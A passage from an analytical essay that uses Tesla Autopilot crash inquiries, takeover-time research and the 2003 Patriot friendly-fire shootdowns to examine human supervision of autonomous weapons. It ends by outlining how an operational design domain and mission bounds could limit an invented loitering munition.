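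Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that, in 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view. It was in view for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's reaction, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

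These drivers had all satisfied Tesla's own attention checks. Before the recall, Autopilot checked mainly for hands on the steering wheel, and a driver can keep a hand there while looking elsewhere. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined this weak check with a system that would drive in a very wide range of situations. Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering and switched its own steering off when the driver pushed harder, which discouraged drivers from staying involved. After an accidental switch-off, a confused driver had little time to react. In 43 of 55 sampled cases, the crash came within five seconds.

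None of this gives a crash rate. The inquiry could not measure how often supervision works, because there is no crash to investigate when an attentive driver brakes in time. NHTSA also found that Tesla's data missed many crashes, including some severe ones. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added to the list in November. Without the miles driven, nobody can tell from these counts whether the systems are becoming more dangerous or are being used more.

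Automation that was on during a crash is not necessarily to blame for it. In one fatal crash in Texas, the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Juries have had to decide who is responsible when a driver fails to supervise the automation. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that Tesla argued McGee was entirely at fault. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in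 punitive damages.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, supported by business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. It has since settled other cases, including one over a collision with a parked fire engine (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). The Florida jury held McGee mostly responsible, but it did not accept that naming a human as supervisor removes the responsibility of the company that designed the job.

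Weapon designers could make the same mistake as carmakers who treated pressure on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. The pressure showed that someone was in the driver's seat, but not what that person was looking at or thinking about. A log of an operator's button presses would likewise show only that someone was at the console.

An operator who is watching the screen can also fail to supervise by deferring to the machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied this tendency, known as automation bias, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human and others from an AI system, and the study described these advisers as more or less competent.

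People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

This experiment is closer to a military decision than anything in the car studies, but the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. They were also judging advice they had just received rather than keeping watch for hours. The experiment is therefore most relevant to weapons that recommend targets for approval, while the Tesla crashes are more relevant to operators who watch a drone or an air-defence screen on which almost nothing goes wrong. An operator could fail in either way, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the other. For instance, a camera that confirms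 where the operator is looking cannot show whether the operator disagrees with the machine often enough.

### Limits that only a manual sets

Tesla's report on the December 2023 recall, which NHTSA published, states that the basic version of Autopilot's automatic steering is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", where no traffic crosses at junctions. That is a clear operational design domain (ODD), but drivers could switch the system on elsewhere.

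The consequences were apparent by May 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway and the car's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In 2017 the board advised makers of Level 2 cars to add safeguards to confine these systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver was killed.

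According to the board's 2020 report on that crash, Tesla held that limits of this kind do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. SAE's standard allows this at Level 2, but leaving the decision to the driver made safety depend on the same person whose attention was in doubt. In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y struck the side of a turning lorry on a rural Virginia highway with cross traffic. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

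The recall covered about two million cars and was supposed to strengthen the warnings and reduce misuse. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the old one, after 20 further crashes in cars that had received it. A driver could easily reverse part of the remedy, and that part worked only if the owner found it and turned it on, which made it little better than a line in the manual. Fortune (2024) identified one feature that owners had to turn on, a more noticeable slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot disengages.

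Most drivers seem to respect written limits on where to use automation. In IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), volunteers drove a Range Rover or a Volvo for four weeks and mostly used the automation on the roads it was designed for, though some may have used it elsewhere. A written limit can therefore reduce misuse but not rule it out.

A driver who wants to comply may also be unable to. Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

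In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry, which NHTSA (2026) estimates affects 3.2 million vehicles. Its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that conditions had disabled part of the system, or that they needed to intervene. A driver can see fog, but not how much of the road it hides from a camera. The car had left its ODD, and neither the car nor the driver detected this in time. A separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), concerns cars that broke traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

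Written limits are more binding in an army than in a car owner's manual, because mission bounds come as an order and an officer who ignores them can face a court martial. The Department of Defense's rule on attacks not finished in the allotted time also goes further than anything SAE asks of Level 2.

However, orders bind people, so a limit on a munition in flight has to be built into the munition. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on military lorries within two kilometres of a bridge, between noon and two o'clock. The crew could launch at half past one and then lose contact. If the drone has no clock or map that limits its attack, it may chase a lorry into the next village at a quarter past two, even though the crew obeyed the order. Limits based on visibility or the presence of civilians are even harder to build in, because the weapon has to detect a change before it can react. How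 engineers could enforce such limits, and how anyone could check them, is a separate problem.

### Are soldiers better supervisors than car buyers?

Weapon operators can't be assumed to behave like the owners in the IIHS survey. Anyone with a licence and enough money can buy a Tesla without being tested on their understanding of Autopilot, whereas armed forces select their operators, train them on a particular weapon, test them and discipline them. Operators also know that a mistake could kill someone, while a commuter thinks mainly about getting home.

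The objection is strongest for names, because people who have spent weeks learning what a system cannot do have little need to guess from its label. It also applies to some extent to deference to the machine, since the most knowledgeable participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were less prone to automation bias than those who knew a little. But the same result suggests that a few days of instruction might turn a wary novice into someone who knows just enough to be overconfident. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so this is only a possibility, but it matters for armies that hand out cheap targeting modules in large numbers.

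Training also works better for some things than others. In the second of its 2019 studies, IIHS gave half of 80 volunteers a short introduction to the symbols on a Mercedes dashboard display, then showed all of them videos of the display. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when the lane-centring system was inactive, while many of the trained ones got it right. Even the trained ones often could not explain why it had stopped. Most people in both groups were confused when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. A military course would cover far more, but an operator who can read a warning light may still not understand what the system has failed to detect.

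Training helps least with attention. In March 2018 an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the operator at the wheel and was paying her to watch the road, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for cutting the number in each car from two to one. Military crews work under stricter discipline, but trained operators of the American Patriot air-defence system still shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

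The Uber case also suggests safeguards that are available to an army but not to a car maker. An army can put a second person at the console, keep watches short and monitor the operators. It can also feed false alarms and staged errors into the system so that operators regularly have something to catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. Good automation makes so few mistakes that an operator might otherwise go months without seeing one. But these measures require spare people and quiet hours, which a unit under attack may not have.

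## Can a human take over a weapon in time?

Level 3 deals with the inattention of Level 2 drivers by permitting it. The driver may watch a film or answer emails, but must take the wheel when a takeover request arrives, even if they were absorbed in the film a moment earlier. The operator of a Step 3 weapon would be in much the same position. Whether this arrangement is good depends on how long people need to take over and how much time they have.

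### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the takeover in detail. It covers automated lane keeping, which is in effect Level 3 motorway driving, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A takeover goes as follows:

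1. Before anything goes wrong, the car checks that the driver could respond. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they have not, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a reaction it issues a takeover request.
2. The car also issues a request when it meets something it cannot handle. For a surprise, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the request comes as soon as the car detects the problem. For a foreseeable event, such as the driver's exit, it must come early enough for the car to stop first if nobody responds.
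3. The car keeps driving, though it may slow down. It immediately shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens, and within four seconds it must make the request more insistent.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better. After a severe failure it may skip the ten seconds.
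5. Once stopped, the car stays put until a human moves it, and the driver cannot switch the system back on without restarting the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and roughly another 160 metres while braking at that rate. Unless the car slows down earlier, a takeover request has to come more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit.

If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system itself to brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle, without relying on the driver. Takeover requests are for problems that can wait ten seconds, so a human veto may not be an adequate safeguard on a weapon that reacts faster than that.

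### Hands are faster than understanding

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles per hour to take over when nothing was urgent. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26.

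Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of the experiments staged an emergency, which probably lowered the average. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a phone or had their eyes on another task, and faster when they had already practised a takeover. Times also tended to vary more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, so a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others without enough time.

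These studies measure the time until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button, but a driver can do any of those without knowing what is going on. Researchers usually divide situation awareness into three stages, according to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022): noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver can put a hand on the wheel before completing the first stage.

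In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, lasting from one to 20 seconds, and asked them to recreate the scene in a top-down view. Participants' placement of the other cars stopped improving once clips lasted about seven to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Participants were watching the screen from the start, so these times don't include the time a driver would need to stop another activity and look at the road.

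In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) argue that Level 3 expects an appropriate response from a driver who may not have time to give one. One improvement they consider is giving the machine authority to act when the driver does not. Regulation 157 does this by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond. But if a car can always stop itself safely, its driver is needed more to continue the journey than to prevent a crash.

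Few European buyers can now get a car with Level 3 automation. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. It left the system out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and has also dropped it from the revised EQS, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). BMW does not offer Level 3 on its facelifted 7 Series, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. In December 2025, by contrast, China's industry ministry approved two models for Level 3 use on limited stretches of road.

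BMW cited weak demand, so the retreat from Level 3 is not evidence that drivers failed to take over. It does suggest that keeping takeovers manageable makes a system less useful. Drive Pilot worked only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 64 km/h, by day, in good weather and on roads that Mercedes had mapped in detail. Those limits gave the driver time to take over, but the system could do little within them. Mercedes has turned to a Level 2 system with a much wider operational design domain and plans to move straight to Level 4.

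### The Patriot shootdowns

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), anyone supervising an autonomous system needs to understand the situation and have enough time and a means to intervene. The best-documented combat test of this is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

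John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Crews were at first instructed not to use automatic mode, but that changed after it seemed to succeed in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles that came in too fast for step-by-step human control.

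On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

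According to some accounts of the shootdowns, the operators had about ten seconds to veto an attack. The British inquiry found that this crew had about a minute to decide, roughly six times what a driver gets under Regulation 157, and still made the wrong decision. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

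In the second case, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters took over without knowing what state the system was in and ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted.

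According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), American Patriot units attacked 11 targets in that war: nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a Defense Science Board study reported by SpaceNews. Most of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery in firing mode, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. But when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still make a large share of its attacks on its own side.

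Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer was mostly about training and staffing. Crews were good at the fixed routines they had practised but had little experience of ambiguous tracks. After 1991 the Army had cut its crews' training and experience level, assuming that a more automated system needs less expertise. Hawley believes it needs more, because operators have to know how the automation reaches its conclusions before they can tell when it is wrong. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if it is classified differently in doctrine.

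The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, it still moved people out of the job before they had mastered it, and similar errors had recurred in tests that departed from the script. Hawley had also come to doubt that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon, and he expected takeovers in self-driving cars to go badly for the same reasons. This is one expert's judgement about one weapon, though Hawley had set out the main risks in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns.

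### How much time is there?

A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 400 metres in ten seconds. If the operator receives a takeover request when the drone is 400 metres from the target, and needs seven seconds to understand the scene, the operator has three seconds, or 120 metres of flight, left to decide and act.

Air defence seems to allow more time, but the operator can use only part of it. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds. Suppose the defenders want to hit it at least five kilometres out, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second. The missile passes the five-kilometre mark 50 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs about eight seconds to get there, so it must leave by the 42nd second. If the radar takes ten seconds to establish and classify the track, the operator has about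 32 seconds to decide. Three missiles at once leave little more than ten seconds for each. A ballistic missile closing at 1,500 metres per second would cover the whole 20 kilometres in about 13 seconds, too little time for an operator to read the display.

These calculations assume that the request reaches the operator. In a car, it travels about a metre from the dashboard to the driver, and an enemy has little chance to interfere. A drone sends its request by radio, which an enemy can jam. Russia's portable jammers have a range of 200 to 300 metres, which a drone flying at 40 metres per second crosses in five to seven and a half seconds. If the drone sends its request ten seconds before impact, the operator may have only two and a half seconds before the link fails. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' studies needed slightly longer than that just to grab the wheel.

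When a driver does not respond to a takeover request, a car's cabin camera can show that the driver is asleep or ill, and the car stops in any case. When an operator does not respond, the weapon's software cannot determine whether the operator has agreed, is still thinking, has died or never received the request. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the weapon will carry on or stop if it receives no reply. If it carries on, an enemy who jams the link removes the human veto, but if it stops, jamming protects the target. This gives armed forces a strong motive to choose weapons that carry on, as the makers of target-locking drones have done for the last few hundred metres.

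### What is a safe stop for a weapon?

A live warhead stays dangerous after the weapon stops, so stopping is not enough to make the weapon safe. The designer can choose among roughly four responses to a failure, a lost link or an exit from the ODD.

| Response | When it lowers the risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack and keep flying | The weapon has fuel and may regain its link | It has to do something else when the fuel runs out |
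| Return to a landing site | The weapon can land and still knows where it is | It brings a live warhead back to its own side, or an enemy follows it home |
| Self-destruct | It is high up or over empty ground | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Go inert | A reliable mechanism disables the fuse | Unexploded material stays behind, and nobody nearby can tell that it is harmless |

Aborting is the closest equivalent to a driver braking, and some weapons already allow it. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and the operator of a Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, can wave it off shortly before impact. Both depend on a human command and a working link, so neither helps when the link fails. A weapon that must abort on its own needs a rule for when to do so, such as aborting if it loses its lock on the target.

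A drone that destroys itself over the sea may harm nobody, but over a market it could do as much damage as the attack would have. Flying home or diving into an empty field avoids that damage only if the drone can navigate, and the jamming that cuts the radio link may also block satellite positioning. The best response therefore depends on the flight and may change during it.

International law already contains a numerical standard for something like a minimal risk condition. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1996) covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and each needs a backup that disables it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The standard allows for some failures and requires two mechanisms that fail in different ways. But it gives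 most mines up to a month to destroy themselves, while a drone must reach a safe state within seconds.

All four responses rest on the assumption that a weapon does less harm by not attacking. This may be false for a weapon that defends people. The hazard ahead of a car usually stays where it is when the car stops, but a missile keeps coming when an air-defence battery stops firing.

In the second Patriot case, putting the launchers on standby reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but left the troops they defended more exposed. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18 in the resulting confusion, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a unit to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". The order did no harm, because Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic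 missiles at targets the units were defending.

No fixed default, whether to fire or to hold fire, suits every situation. Suppose a radar track is either a missile that would kill 20 people if it got through or a friendly jet with a crew of two. If only lives count and the interceptor never misses, firing does less expected harm when the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent. If the track could instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 200 in 220, or about 91 per cent. Given the same track, a battery should therefore hold fire near a civil air route but might reasonably fire when defending an isolated outpost. An engineer cannot set one default for the life of the weapon, though a commander can set one for a particular place and a few hours.

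The American rule requires a weapon to stop or seek further input when it cannot finish an attack as intended. This works well for a drone searching for lorries to attack. But when a battery is under fire, stopping can get people killed, and there may be nobody available to give further input.

### Approval before the attack

If takeovers are this unreliable, it makes more sense to put the human decision earlier. A weapon that needs prior approval does not attack until a person agrees, so a distracted operator or a jammed link leads to no attack, whereas a weapon under a veto attacks unless a person objects in time. With prior approval, the person also chooses when to begin, can take as long as the target allows, and doesn't have to stay alert for hours waiting for a rare mistake. Both Hawley's laboratory and the Defense Science Board recommended in 2004 that Patriot move in this direction,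 with soldiers making the final decision to fire.

A person who must approve a launch can still make a bad decision. By the British account, the crew that destroyed the Tornado had a minute to think and launched the missile themselves. They had little information besides the computer's classification, and the inquiry thought that more complete information from battalion headquarters would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft. Puscas recounts that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a confusing display made them think it was descending towards the ship. Human approval is most useful when the person giving it has a source of information other than the machine requesting it.

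People also misidentify aircraft in cases where investigators have not yet established that automation contributed. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported the military's admission two days later. No public data allow a fair comparison between mistakes in human-approved attacks and mistakes in automatic ones under similar conditions.

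Human approval takes time. If a request takes half a minute, a lorry travelling at 50 km/h moves about 400 metres and may disappear under trees. In the air-defence example, an operator who needed 20 seconds per missile could approve only one shot in the available 32 seconds and would have to let the other two missiles through. For this reason, Hawley accepts nearly autonomous operation against a mass ballistic-missile attack, despite his doubts. He warns that operators who intervene too much can also cause a defence to fail.

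A human should normally approve each attack on a target that can wait, including most buildings and parked vehicles and many moving ones. Some targets may be lost during the delay, but the military can usually bear that. Exceptions are easier to justify for defence against incoming missiles, because waiting may lead to deaths and a commander can clear friendly aircraft from part of the sky beforehand. Even then, a human can set limits in advance, for example by approving automatic fire only in one sector, against tracks above a certain speed, for the next 20 minutes.

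Approval given in advance can become outdated before the weapon reaches its target. A drone that flies ten kilometres at 40 metres per second arrives more than four minutes after its operator approved the attack, and a loitering munition may arrive hours later. The longer the gap, the more the approval depends on limits the weapon can apply by itself after the human has stopped watching.

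## What would an operational design domain for a weapon contain?

An operational design domain (ODD) for a weapon would be of little use unless it distinguished the conditions the weapon was designed for from what a commander has ordered and from what the law forbids. People who discuss autonomous weapons tend to call all three "limits". Suppose a commander orders an attack on howitzers north of a river between noon and two o'clock. The order sets a time, an area and a type of target, much as a car maker might restrict a feature to dry motorways in daylight. But the car maker's restriction reflects what engineers built the feature to do. The commander's order is a decision about one afternoon, and the river may be the boundary because friendly troops are south of it, regardless of how well the weapon recognises howitzers.

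### Three kinds of limit

A weapon's ODD is the set of conditions in which its designer has shown that it works. This is stricter than SAE's definition, which requires only that the maker intended the system to work in those conditions. The stricter definition makes sense for a weapon because its first serious trial may be a real attack.

Mission bounds are the narrower limits that a commander sets for one use. The law is the third kind of limit. Whether an attack is lawful can change even when the weapon and the order stay the same, for example when a bus stops next to the howitzer.

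An attack should lie inside all three limits. It can fail any one of them while passing the other two:

| Attack | Weapon ODD | Mission bounds | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a howitzer in snow, with a weapon that its makers tested only on bare ground | Outside | Inside | Inside, if the attackers took all feasible precautions |
| On a howitzer one kilometre south of the river | Inside | Outside | Inside |
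| On a howitzer with a crowd of refugees around it | Inside | Inside | Outside, if the expected civilian harm is excessive |

Designers can widen the ODD only after new tests, which may take months. A commander can set mission bounds in minutes and should be free to narrow the ODD but not to widen it. Some commanders under attack will launch in snow even if the ODD excludes it, but with a written ODD they would at least know that nobody has evidence of how the weapon will behave.

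The theory in *Bounded Autonomy*, by the human-factors researcher Schraagen, fits this arrangement. It borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason well only within a simplified model of their situation. Schraagen argues that weapons are likewise autonomous only within a simplified model. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself, which Schraagen calls "platform autonomy", but people, often hundreds of them, decide what it should do and under what constraints. Schraagen calls this human work "mission autonomy", which is confusing because the weapon doesn't do it.

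Schraagen goes too far in concluding that a loitering munition and a guided missile differ only in degree because people set the parameters of both. People also decide what will set off a contact mine. Schraagen's own example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, also counts against this conclusion. Its operators enter minimum and maximum values for an incoming object's speed and angle of approach without knowing which objects will fall within them, and the gun will destroy a friendly aircraft that does.

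A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has been drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and its approach differs from Schraagen's. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets. Bounds make such a weapon more predictable but don't change its classification.

### What farm machines add to the road version

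Unlike a car, a tractor has to work a field as well as drive. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) found that no existing ODD standard fully covered this kind of work. The team, from a subsidiary of the farm-machinery maker CLAAS and two German universities, grades the automation of driving and of field work on separate scales. It also adds a "process" category to the road ODD's scenery, environment and moving objects.

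The process category exists because farm work changes the machine's operating conditions. A cultivator turns a stubble field into a cultivated one, and a cutter bar shortens a crop from 70 centimetres to 20. Felske and colleagues record each change as a "condition-dependent variable" with a starting state, a trigger and an end state.

Weapons change their surroundings too, and much faster. The starting state might be an empty road, the trigger an explosion, and the end state a road with smoke, fleeing families and an ambulance. A second munition that arrives three minutes after the first may therefore be outside its ODD, even though the two are identical and the first attack went as planned. A list of weather and terrain conditions would not cover these changes, so a weapon ODD needs a process category as well.

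A rule for conditions that nobody thought to list would also be useful. A road standard from ASAM, an association that sets standards for automation, offers two modes, one that excludes anything unlisted and one that includes it. Felske and colleagues exclude whatever is unlisted but include every variety of a listed item. For example, "tractor" covers all tractors unless someone narrows it to green tractors, or to green tractors under 200 kilowatts.

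The first half of that rule suits weapons well, but the second half would be dangerous for target types, because "lorry" would cover every lorry in the country. A target list should exclude anything it doesn't mention, at every level of detail down to the model of vehicle.

Felske and colleagues use the example of a driverless tractor tilling stubble. Their first draft of its operational design domain covers fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain or snow is falling. They then imagine scenarios to find the draft's weak points. They exclude slopes steeper than 10 per cent after considering a field in the foothills of the Alps, and exclude snow-covered and frozen ground after considering a pedestrian crossing a snowy field. Later they shrink the area to Germany, because collecting data on all of Europe's conditions would be too complex.

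In another scenario, a very tall person stands half hidden behind crop residue. The tractor's hypothetical software might mistake someone that tall for a tree, so the team excludes people two metres or taller from the ODD.

Tall people will still walk across fields, so excluding them from the tractor's ODD protects them only if somebody keeps them out or the tractor stops when one appears. Likewise, "no civilians present" in a weapon's ODD describes where the weapon works, but somebody still has to make sure that the place fits the description.

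### Time, area and target type

The weapon ODD covers the hours of the day, since a camera that works at noon may fail at dusk, and how long the weapon can search, which depends on fuel or battery. Mission bounds need start and end times, and should state what must be finished by the end time. If two o'clock is only the deadline for selecting a target, the weapon may still explode after that. A deadline for impact is safer for anyone who has been told that the road will be safe by two.

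A time limit is easy to build in because a clock needs no satellite or radio link. It also limits how outdated the commander's approval can become.

Specifying the area takes more than one boundary on a map. A munition has a route, an area it searches and an area in which it may strike, and it might have to cross a town to reach the search area. The strike area should also be smaller than the area the commander has in mind. If, for example, the weapon's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 150 metres and its fragments are dangerous up to 50 metres away, its aim points should stay at least 200 metres inside that area's boundary. This would reduce a square with four-kilometre sides to one with 3.6-kilometre sides, which is about a fifth less area.

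Target type has no counterpart in a car's ODD. A commander thinks of the target as a "howitzer", but the weapon responds to a target profile, a pattern of shape, heat, sound or radar signals. The entry should name the exact models of target that the designers tested, the sensor used, and the distances and angles from which it detected them. It should also list known lookalikes. From above, a mobile crane with a lowered boom might resemble a howitzer with a long barrel.

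The designer must also choose how close a match has to be before the weapon attacks. With a stricter threshold, the weapon attacks fewer cranes but misses more howitzers, so a false-match rate means little unless the specification also gives the rate of missed targets. A separate problem is whether any profile can capture a target's legal status.

### Surroundings, civilians, number of attacks and communications

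The ISO headings for road surroundings carry over fairly well to weapons. A weapon specification can drop lanes and roundabouts but keep rain, smoke, lighting and terrain. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO standard that estimates how likely a military vehicle is to get across a piece of ground and labels the terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. A weapon specification could label its information about civilians in the same way. A commander's screen should clearly distinguish "no civilians, measured by drone at 11:50" from "no civilians, assumed".

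Civilian presence needs two entries. The weapon ODD should state how often the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target, which testers can measure. The mission bounds should state how many civilians are likely to be in the area or near a real target, since that depends on the place and the hour.

A commander can sometimes change the conditions in which a weapon operates. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, lists control of the environment as one of three ways to limit autonomous weapons. Armed forces can restrict a weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. Road builders do something similar when they fence off a motorway. An army can close a road that it holds, but it has little control over traffic behind enemy lines,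 where most loitering munitions search for targets.

A limit on the number of attacks has to apply to the whole group of munitions. A munition that destroys itself can attack only once, but twenty of them can attack twenty times. They also run the same software, so if one mistakes a particular crane for a howitzer, the others probably will too. The group may also need a way to tell which targets its members have already hit.

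Since nobody can approve or stop an attack without a link to the weapon, the specification should state how good the link must be, at which stages of the flight it is required, and what the weapon does if the link fails. It should do the same for satellite navigation, because a weapon that can't determine its position can't stay within a boundary.

### A specification for an invented munition

The table below describes an imaginary loitering munition that searches for howitzers and attacks them without operator approval, though an operator can abort the attack while the link works. The middle column gives the weapon's ODD, and the right-hand column gives the mission bounds for one launch.

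| Condition | Weapon ODD | Mission bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Daylight, with up to 45 minutes of searching | Search from 14:00 to 14:12, with no impact after 14:12 |
| Area | Open farmland on which the makers tested the weapon's navigation | A square of 4 km by 4 km, with aim points at least 200 m inside it |
| Target type | Two named models of self-propelled howitzer, seen from above at up to 1 km | One of the two models |
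| Surroundings | Visibility of at least 3 km, with no snow, smoke or heavy rain | The same, and no search if crops are burning |
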